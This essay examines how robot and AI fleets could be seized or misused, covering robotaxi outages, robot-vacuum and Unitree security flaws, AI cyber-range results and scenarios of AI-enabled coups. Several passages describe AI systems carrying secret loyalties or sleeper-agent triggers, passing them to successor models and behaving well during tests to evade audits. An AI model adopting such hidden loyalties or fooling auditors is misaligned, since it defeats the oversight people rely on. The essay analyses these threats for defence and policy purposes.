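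Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had a more serious failure in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 stopped in the middle of roads, according to a police officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the local fleet at over 1,000. Other drivers ran into some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes, much of it stranded on an elevated ring road.

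Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the likely cause was a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's servers, not the driving software. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) likewise says that losing the link triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. This is the same kind of rule as the warehouse robot's two-second timer. It makes sense for one faulty car but is dangerous when a hundred cars on fast roads follow it together. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), so this explanation remains unconfirmed. There is no public evidence that anyone stopped the cars deliberately.

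Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for autonomous vehicles, which also affected companies uninvolved in the failure. Shares in Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide fell by about 2%, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Authorisation resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), and Apollo Go returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car that loses its connection to respond safely without help from remote staff. This would make accidents like Wuhan's less likely and make cutting a fleet's connection a less effective way to stop it, but it would not prevent the operator from deliberately sending the fleet an order.

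### A deliberate stop across the United States

Waymo gave an order of that kind in November 2026. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running driverless cars on freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Waymo had done the same after similar incidents in May.

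Waymo also recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Waymo runs the cars itself, so it could keep all of them off freeways while its engineers worked on a fix. A traditional car maker would have had to write to thousands of owners and rely on them to follow its advice.

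## How intruders and insiders can take over fleets

Waymo could keep its cars off every freeway because they all depended on servers that Waymo ran. An intruder in those servers might have been able to send the same order. Someone who takes over a control point can do most of what its owner could, because the robots check credentials but not who is using them.

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to study how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted a digital pass meant to prove that he owned that one machine. The servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes, but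 he reported the flaw, and DJI fixed it within weeks.

A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found a similar problem in Shark vacuums, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. Someone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others that used the same regional group of Amazon servers. He took control only of vacuums he had bought, but in 24 hours he counted 673,816 in one region that replied to a command probe. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, took more than four months to fix the flaw after he reported it. Central control had exposed the whole fleet, but it also let the company fix every vacuum at once by changing its own servers, without owners having to install anything.

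How much an intruder gains depends on which control point they capture. Someone who steals the warehouse manager's password can do whatever the manager's tablet allows with 200 robots until the operator cancels the password, which may take minutes or days. A stolen signing key is worse because the thief can use it to change the software on every robot that accepts the key. The manufacturer can't cancel the key centrally, since each robot needs an update to reject it. If the thief sends an update first, the robots may stop accepting the manufacturer's updates.

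### Who might capture a control point

An outside intruder starts with no access and has to find a flaw or steal someone's credentials. Credential theft is common. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations whose cloud systems had been attacked named it as a method.

A dishonest engineer with permission to sign updates could sign a malicious one even if the robots had no security flaws. To guard against this, a company can require a colleague to approve each update and keep records that the engineer can't erase. These precautions are much weaker if the chief executive wants the malicious change and can replace anyone who objects.

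A government can legally require even a supplier with honest staff and excellent security to hand over data or send an update. If it orders an update, the warehouse receives one with a valid signature from its usual supplier, and the government may forbid the supplier to tell its customers.

Someone could train a hidden loyalty into the control model, so that it behaves normally until it receives a certain signal or meets a certain situation. The operator could test the model, approve it and send it to the whole fleet without knowing about the loyalty. Nobody would then have to break in on the day of the attack.

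The Unitree cases below come from outside researchers who mostly tested robots they had on hand. They show what an intruder could have done, but not that anyone did it.

### The remote-access service in Unitree's Go1

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1, a robot dog that costs less than $4,000, came with a remote-access service that Unitree had not told buyers about. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, another Chinese company, Zhexi, developed the service, which businesses normally use to manage their own devices remotely. The service started once the robot detected an internet connection. Anyone with the right key could then connect to any robot that was online and watch through its cameras without logging in. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor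 in product* adds that an attacker could take full control of the dog if its owner had not changed the factory password.

Makris and Finisterre successfully exploited the flaw on each other's robots, but it exposed fewer robots than many headlines implied. The service's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some point, possibly including robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. Only two were still active when the researchers checked, so an intruder could have controlled only those two that day.

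*CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official description of the flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, says that the manufacturer and anyone else with the key could gain complete remote control. Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that it had shut the service down, and that its newer robots were unaffected. It said the hackers had used the key to change data and programs on users' machines "with high-level permission". Unitree therefore agreed with the researchers about how much the key could do, though it blamed the researchers for using it.

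### A Bluetooth flaw that could spread

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a second flaw, in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot's computer. The robots encrypted the connection, but Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* explains that every G1, along with other Unitree models, contained the same encryption key. Makris had published that key in July.

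The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. They raised the possibility that an infected robot could also search for others nearby and infect them automatically. Whether the infection keeps spreading depends on how many others each infected robot infects, on average, before someone repairs it. If the average is one half, a single infected robot leads to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 infected robots in total, and the outbreak dies out. If the average is two, the number of new infections doubles at every step. The 200 humanoids in the logistics firm's warehouse would be much more exposed than robots in separate laboratories.

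Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. By then, police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the police but they had ignored him.

A year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found another way to break in. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate flaws in the G1 EDU, the version for researchers. One of the attacks began over Bluetooth and needed the robot's own secret key. Unitree's servers gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account because they didn't check who owned the robot. Laflamme went further than the 2025 demonstration by using one G1 to attack another, but he tested this only on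 two robots in one room.

Paganini (2026) writes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the attack worked on any G1 within range, but The Hacker News says nobody has confirmed that it works on versions other than the EDU. Paganini adds that an attacker could, among other things, have switched off collision detection on a captured robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

Unitree responded much better this time. In July 2026, before Laflamme published, it added the missing ownership check to its servers, which was enough to stop the attack he had demonstrated. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new robot software on 1 September and paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards. The new software reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. In October another critical flaw appeared in some versions of the Go2's software,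 according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), which gives a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and lists no known attacks that use the flaw.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined what a G1 does when no intruder is involved. He took one apart, copied its files, monitored its network connections and recorded some outgoing messages before the robot encrypted them. Within seconds of starting, the G1 connected to two servers that he traced to China. The messages contained battery voltages, motor temperatures, joint positions, the robot's tilt and direction, and a list of running programs. He found no notice to the user, request for consent or way to opt out. One of the robot's two connected programs also handled updates and received commands, so information could travel both ways.

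The study says that the G1 also transmits sound and images, but infers this from the robot's capabilities. The microphones feed a data stream inside the robot, and the software includes a component for sending video to Amazon's cloud, but the recorded messages contained neither sound nor pictures. Over ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, a combined rate of less than 3 kilobits per second. Ordinary video needs hundreds of times as much. The study also gives transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. At those rates, the robot would have sent more than 100 megabytes in ten minutes, about 500 times what Mayoral-Vilches counted. The byte counts make it very unlikely that the G1 was streaming video to those servers during the test, though they don't rule out that someone could switch on a stream later.

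Mayoral-Vilches then ran an AI agent on the robot to look for ways into Unitree's servers. The agent found login certificates that any program on the robot could read and mapped the services that might accept them. The servers rejected its attempts to connect without credentials, and the study reports no successful entry with the certificates. If such an attack worked, someone who bought one robot might reach a control point for the whole fleet.

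Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and could benefit from his conclusion that only defensive AI can protect companies from hacked humanoids. But he also said Unitree's security was probably the most elaborate he had seen in a commercial robot. In its 29 September statement, Unitree mentioned "network-related issues" but did not say whether the G1 would stop sending this data.

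### Carelessness or design

None of these findings shows whether Unitree left the openings on purpose. Makris told Axios he couldn't say whether the Go1's service was a deliberate back door or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The researchers had found remains of an older remote-access program in the same robot and wondered whether Unitree had planned a paid service and never finished it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the flaw intentional, but he gave Axios no evidence beyond the flaw.

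DJI, a Chinese company, and SharkNinja, an American one, made similar mistakes by letting one machine's credentials work on many others. Their cases make carelessness a plausible explanation for Unitree's flaws too. They don't rule out intent, because a company that wanted a back door would have good reason to make it look like a mistake. Internal design documents or server records showing Unitree staff using the access could settle the question, but neither is public.

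Unitree's long list of known flaws is also partly a result of its low prices. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on its robots because they can afford them, so a maker of expensive robots with no published flaws may have had fewer people looking for them. For a buyer worried about intruders, how quickly a company fixes flaws in its robots may matter as much as where they were made, which the US import ban treats as a sign of risk. Modern Robotics describes a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Only about half of the robot-specific entries (127 of 255) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. An intruder could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network without a login or any help from the user.

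### One flaw in many machines

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a cause. Unitree's robots are prone to this. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official description of the 2025 Bluetooth flaw, says that all the company's models use software derived from the same code, so the flaw affected two kinds of robot dog and two kinds of humanoid.

Suppose that an army runs its robots on ten systems, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each. If the systems are fully independent, the chance that all ten fall is

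0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about one in ten trillion. If all ten contain the same component and the 5% flaw is in that component, they all fall together with probability 5%.

| Outcome | Ten independent systems | Ten systems with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one falls | 40% | 5% |
| Five or more fall | 1 in 16,000 | 5% |
| All ten fall | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Average number that fall | 0.5 | 0.5 |

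The average loss is the same in both cases, but a small breach leaves at least some robots that can respond, which a shared flaw may not. Independent systems make a small breach eight times as likely, so an army that only counted incidents might miss this advantage and conclude that variety had made it less safe.

Even a little sharing removes most of the benefit of using separate systems. If the ten systems are otherwise independent but all use a chip that has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance of losing all ten rises from one in ten trillion to about 1%. Buyers may not know what their systems share. An army could buy from ten companies and later learn that they all used the same Bluetooth software, rented servers from the same host, or relied on the same AI to write their code.

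### Hacking military robots

Forethought argues that a small group could overthrow a government by exploiting a shared flaw. In its scenario, an army has replaced many of its soldiers with fully autonomous robots, and a few people have sole access to an AI that is far better at hacking than anything the defenders have. The AI finds flaws in many military systems at once, and the group disables some of the robots and takes command of others.

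Many of these robots might share flaws because AI from a single company had designed most of them, and that AI might reuse the same techniques and software under pressure to deliver quickly. The group also wouldn't need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In its example, a president in conflict with the legislature hacks into a wide range of military AI systems at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law.

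Disabling robots is generally easier than commanding them. Even without knowing how to steer the robots, an attacker who blocks the link to a fleet may set off timers that make them stop. Plotters would then need to command only enough robots to hold a few buildings.

Forethought acknowledges that today's military systems are neither autonomous nor widespread enough for this. Some of them have basic security flaws, though. Armed forces and security teams already use the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American firm Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) says that anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw could let an attacker disconnect the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE had listed no fix as of July, and its October 2025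 notice of the same name had already reported one critical and two high-severity flaws in an earlier version. But an attacker would have to be on each robot's local network, so these flaws make it possible to steal a single robot but not to seize a fleet.

### How well AI can break into networks

Forethought published its argument in April 2025, when AI was much worse at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of its easier ranges, which takes 32 steps. An early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a range that simulates an industrial control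 system, which operates physical machinery.

On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

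The conditions favoured the attackers because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

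Neither set of results shows an AI taking over robots. They may be more relevant to robot companies than to armies, because a robot maker's servers, staff passwords and update system sit on an ordinary company network. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an attacker could make 100 attempts for $16,800, less than the $20,000 Paganini gives as the price of one G1. Good defenders would probably notice long before the hundredth attempt, and a careful manufacturer keeps its signing key on a separate device, where a network intruder can't copy it.

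An AI could also find a mathematical weakness in the algorithm used to sign updates, which could let an attacker forge a signature without stealing the key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, so the statement doesn't establish whether any particular robot's update signatures are vulnerable.

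### Isolated networks, varied systems and AI for defence

An army can keep its robots off the public internet, so that nobody could reach them the way Azdoufal reached the vacuums. This makes an attack harder but still possible. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. Military robots also need routes in for orders, maintenance and new software. Isolation offers even less protection against the president in Forethought's example, whose officials may be allowed to use those routes.

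Buying from several suppliers would make the robots more varied, but this protects less as attackers improve. An attacker with a 5% chance of capturing each of ten independent systems would almost never capture them all. If an AI raised that chance to 50%, the attacker would capture five or more systems 62% of the time. At 90%, the attacker would capture all ten in about a third of attempts. Forethought's argument therefore doesn't depend entirely on shared flaws, because a capable enough attacker could capture independent systems one by one.

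The third objection is that defenders will have the same AI. So far, rival companies have usually caught up within months. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK institute's full simulated attacks. The institute took this as a sign that recent progress was not limited to one family of models. Defenders can also use such models to find flaws before attackers do. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude found a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for security chips, and that the developers have since fixed it.

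Forethought recommends using the strongest hacking AI to secure government and military systems before armies deploy robots widely. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but let selected companies, including Apple and Google, use it to strengthen their defences. This helps the selected companies, but it means that one company chooses which defenders get access, and anyone inside that company who wanted to misuse the model would already be able to use it.

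Defenders need time to fix flaws as well as find them. An AI might find a hundred flaws overnight, but an army would still have to test the new software on armed robots, and an attacker needs only one flaw to remain open. Equal access to AI is therefore most reassuring for systems that can be repaired quickly, and repairs to robots have been slow so far.

### Secret loyalties

Forethought uses "secret loyalty" to mean an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or institution it appears to serve. A robot with a secret loyalty might follow its army's orders for years and then obey an outsider. Its software would pass the signature check because the army had approved it without knowing about the loyalty.

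Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a senior executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, an employee or a foreign state might also try. In April 2025, it thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent system, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they encounter a trigger, but their deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects this to become easier as AI systems take over AI research, because an executive could then have them do the technical work.

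A secret loyalty could pass from one AI system to the next because AI helps build its successors. A model that writes training code, produces training examples or grades another model's answers can influence what the new model learns. If it is secretly loyal to the executive, it could use that influence to give the new model the same loyalty, and the new model could do the same to its successor. An army might thoroughly examine the system it buys and never see the earlier model where the loyalty began. The loyalty won't necessarily carry over, because each new model's training might weaken it or make it easier to notice, and people may check the data and code.

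Auditors can look for a secret loyalty in the model's behaviour, its internal workings, or the records of its development. Behavioural tests can catch a model that misbehaves in situations the auditors think to try, but they can't prove that no trigger exists. If the trigger were a random 12-digit number, auditors who tried a million numbers a day would need more than 2,700 years to try them all. A capable model might also detect the tests and behave well during them.

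Access to a model's internals and training data helps auditors find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could only question the model from outside, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew to look for something suspicious, and the people who had hidden the aim wanted to improve auditing.

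Forethought wants auditors who are independent of the company to have the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced both, the history of changes to that code, and other logs. The history matters because inserting a hidden loyalty may require unusual methods, which could be easier to recognise in the code than in the finished model. The auditors could still fail if the company's AI were much better at hiding loyalties than the auditors' AI was at finding them.

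Repeated audits help only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose one audit has a 30% chance of catching a secret loyalty. Five independent audits would all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all five used the same method and shared its blind spot, the chance of missing it would stay at 70%.

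## What changes when robots replace soldiers and workers

A fleet of robots gives its controller much more power if the robots do work that would otherwise need willing people. Rulers have always depended on such people, and any of them might refuse. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern many, since the many are always stronger. He concluded that governments rest on opinion, meaning that people obey because they think the government benefits everyone or that the ruler has a right to rule.

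Hume thought that fear alone could not hold up a government, because one man's physical strength is limited and a tyrant needs other people to frighten his subjects for him. An Egyptian sultan might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead the Mamluks, his slave soldiers, "like men, by their opinion". Robots that could do the Mamluks' work would let the sultan use force wherever he stationed them, whatever anyone thought of him.

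Political scientists use selectorate theory to explain how leaders stay in power, based on how many people they have to satisfy. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader can't do without. In a democracy the winning coalition may be millions of voters, while a dictator may need only a few hundred officers and officials.

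The size of the coalition a leader depends on affects how he buys its support. Suppose he can spend $1 billion a year. If he needs the support of 5 million voters, he has only $200 for each, so he will probably please more of them by building roads and hospitals. A leader who needs only 500 officers can pay each of them $2 million and neglect the hospitals. If robots replaced most of the soldiers and he needed only 50 officers, he could pay them at the same rate and keep $900 million.

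The coalition would also gain the people who hold the robots' signing key or run their command servers. They could stop the robots from working, so the leader would have to keep them loyal too.

### Why soldiers watch each other

Suppose that a leader needs several people's help to carry out an illegal order, and that each of them complies with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone complies is

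0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 when the leader needs five people

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 when the leader needs a hundred.

On these figures, replacing 95 of the hundred people with obedient robots would raise the leader's chances from less than 1% to 77%.

But soldiers don't decide independently, because each wants to know what the others will do. Suppose that nine times in ten the plot looks certain to succeed and everyone joins in. One time in ten it looks doomed, and each person joins with probability 0.5. Each person still complies 95% of the time on average, but the chance that all hundred comply is now

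0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Needing only five people would barely improve a plotter's chances. A large number of soldiers may therefore be a much weaker safeguard than the first calculation suggests, and a plotter may gain more by appearing likely to win than by needing fewer accomplices.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh found evidence for this in 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and in data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

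Suppose an officer thinks that a coup will succeed with probability *p*, and that joining a failed coup would cost him four times as much as opposing a successful one. He does better to join if

4 × (1 − p) < p,

so he joins only if he thinks the coup has more than an 80% chance. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. This would explain why they rush to capture broadcasters. It also helps explain why coups usually kill few people, as officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on fellow soldiers.

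The theory doesn't explain every case. The Strategy Bridge points out that Turkey's 2016 coup plotters captured the state broadcaster and CNN Türk but still failed. In Ghana in 1967, middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. A robot army would not protect a government this way unless its designers had provided for it.

### An army that obeys one person

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills needed to seize power, such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers completely. They noted in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. They think their argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships.

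Robots are expected to become cheap. One rough estimate is that a humanoid costs $18 an hour, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 10,000 humanoids day and night would cost about $1.6 billion a year at $18 an hour, but about $88 million at $1, which many companies and some individuals could afford.

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. The first is singular loyalty, where developers openly build an AI system to obey one person or small group. The second is secret loyalty, which the system's buyers don't know about. The third is sole access to the most capable AI, which a few people could use to plan, hack or design weapons. These can reinforce each other. For example, a head of state with sole access to the best AI could ask it how to get the army to deploy robots loyal to him.

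Singular loyalty is the simplest of the three because nobody has to hide anything. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, who is commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

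Forethought calls this a flawed command structure. It could arise without anyone planning a coup, because a commander-in-chief has authority over the army, and officials may not trust a machine to judge whether an order is legal. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators judge whether those instructions are legal. If an army removed the operators and changed nothing else, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

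A leader could also replace civil servants with AI. Forethought imagines a popular president doing this with AI that gives priority to presidential instructions. Some officials resign, but the courts let the president go ahead. The president could then enforce neglected laws against opponents, which today would take more investigators than the government has. Replacing staff this way would be especially dangerous in bodies that are supposed to restrain a president, such as electoral commissions.

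Robots could also help a ruler stay in power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought warns that a dictator could build a police force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings. After a coup, the new ruler could also replace the people who had helped, which might make potential allies hesitate to join.

A coup is usually defined as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the elite to remove the sitting leader, so some of these scenarios, such as a sitting president taking over the courts, don't count as coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could weaken civilian control of government, treats this kind of consolidation separately and rates it as more plausible than a coup because it doesn't need a separate group of plotters. The rarity of military coups in established democracies is therefore only weak evidence that presidents won't consolidate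 power this way.

### Why part of an army might be enough

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry one out. A battalion usually has between several hundred and a thousand soldiers, so those few might make up only 2% of an army of 100,000. The plotters can succeed without defeating the rest of the army, as long as they keep most of it in barracks until they look like the new government.

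Singh's theory suggests how a small robot force might achieve this. An officer who will back a coup only if he thinks it has an 80% chance of success may decide to back it when he sees 2,000 robots around parliament, especially if he knows that they won't desert. Plotters could also deceive officers directly, even if every soldier were human. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that everyone receives a message at once saying that the coup has broad support.

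A coup that relied on robots might meet more armed resistance than one that relied on human battalions. If officers hold back from fighting a coup partly because they don't want to kill fellow soldiers, they may be quicker to fire on machines. The plotters' robots would also have to be near the capital, since a thousand supply robots on a distant border would be of little use.

### Losing bargaining power as workers and taxpayers

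Unarmed people can restrain a government because it needs their work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI took over the work, people could lose influence even if nobody seized power. They might keep the right to vote, but companies and officials would have less reason to care what they wanted. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a narrower version in which officials still sign the decisions, but the computer systems they depend on determine what they can decide.

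Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on workers. If half the workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose about $30 billion, or 30% of its revenue. Then suppose automation raises its revenue to $200 billion, with $190 billion coming in equal shares from ten robot and AI companies and only $10 billion from workers. The same strike would cost the government 2.5% of its revenue. If one of the companies moved abroad, the government would lose 9.5%, so it would have good reason to listen to that company before it listened to half the workforce.

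*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to life in oil states. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing educated, productive citizens, so it has less reason to pay for schools or tolerate demands for a say in how the money is spent. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the same incentives for governments and companies everywhere. Forethought also mentions this possibility and adds that it would leave citizens less able to resist a coup.

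Research on oil states supports only part of the comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In a 2015 review of later studies, he concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

Haber and Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, some since the nineteenth century, and found that governments didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. On this view, many oil states may be undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil wealth. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, and that the harm to democracy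 appeared after that.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of robots on politics will depend partly on who gets the profits. A government that owned the robot companies would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If private companies kept most of the money, the government might need its citizens less but depend heavily on the companies. The evidence explains why dictators survive better than it explains why democracies collapse. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is.

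The comparison with oil states may be too optimistic, because even a king rich from oil needs guards who will obey, whereas robots could replace the guards as well as the taxpayers. But oil revenue is also easy for a government to capture because the oil lies in one place under its control. Ownership of robots could be spread much more widely, for instance through pension funds, and while governments still need voters, those voters could demand a share of the profits. That share would protect people's incomes but would not restore their power to strike.

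*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a paper on AI and law, argues by contrast that AI will make dictatorships less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave them with more unemployed and angry citizens. This seems right as long as people still do the policing, since police officers have relatives among the unemployed, but it becomes doubtful once robots do the policing too. The order in which machines replace people therefore matters a lot. A country that automates its offices and factories long before its army will keep an important safeguard in the meantime.

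### How many people robots still need in 2026

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how far robots can replace soldiers. Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that the robots completed 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026, more than four times as many as in January. Small Wars Journal reports that ground robots handle about 80% of front-line logistics.

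Ground robots do much less of the fighting. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) reports that only 2% of their tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are combat, while about 95% involve supplies or evacuation. If the whole army had the same mix, ground robots would have gone on about 670 combat missions in November.

In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, Tucha (2026) interviewed the commander of a unit that carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations with robots in nine months. The unit grew out of a platoon that once defended a position for 45 days using only one machine-gun robot. The commander said that two explosive robots could destroy a dugout, a job that would otherwise take up to eight soldiers. The unit claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but that figure counts everyone it would otherwise have had to send, most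 of whom would presumably have survived.

Russian sources claim that a much larger attack, with 28 armed ground robots, took place near the town of Lyman in autumn 2026, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Eighteen of the robots reportedly carried anti-tank weapons, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were meant to blow themselves up. The same sources say Russian troops repelled the attack.

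People still steer most of these machines. In late August a Ukrainian brigade tested an AI navigation system on a 17-hour combat mission (Militarnyi, *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*, 2026). The manufacturer called it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles, but the company is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS. In November another unit's robot drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route that soldiers had already scanned (Mukhina, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, 2026). Its crew watched for mines and Russian drones instead of steering.

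Armies seldom publish how many people each robot needs, and the number depends on which jobs they count. Around 2010, US Air Force officials said that keeping one Predator or Reaper drone patrol going around the clock took roughly 170 to 180 people, including the analysts who studied the video. Small ground robots need far fewer. The number of people per robot should fall as one person learns to control several machines. The Israeli company Aeronautics says it has demonstrated this with drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

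Suppose an army runs 1,000 robots around the clock in three shifts. If each robot needs one driver at a time, the army needs 3,000 drivers. If each robot also needs 20 hours of repairs a week, the army needs 500 mechanics working 40 hours each. Software that let one driver handle ten robots would cut the number of drivers to 300, but the army would still need 500 mechanics. Better autonomy would therefore reduce the number of people who could refuse to attack much faster than the number who could refuse to fix the robots.

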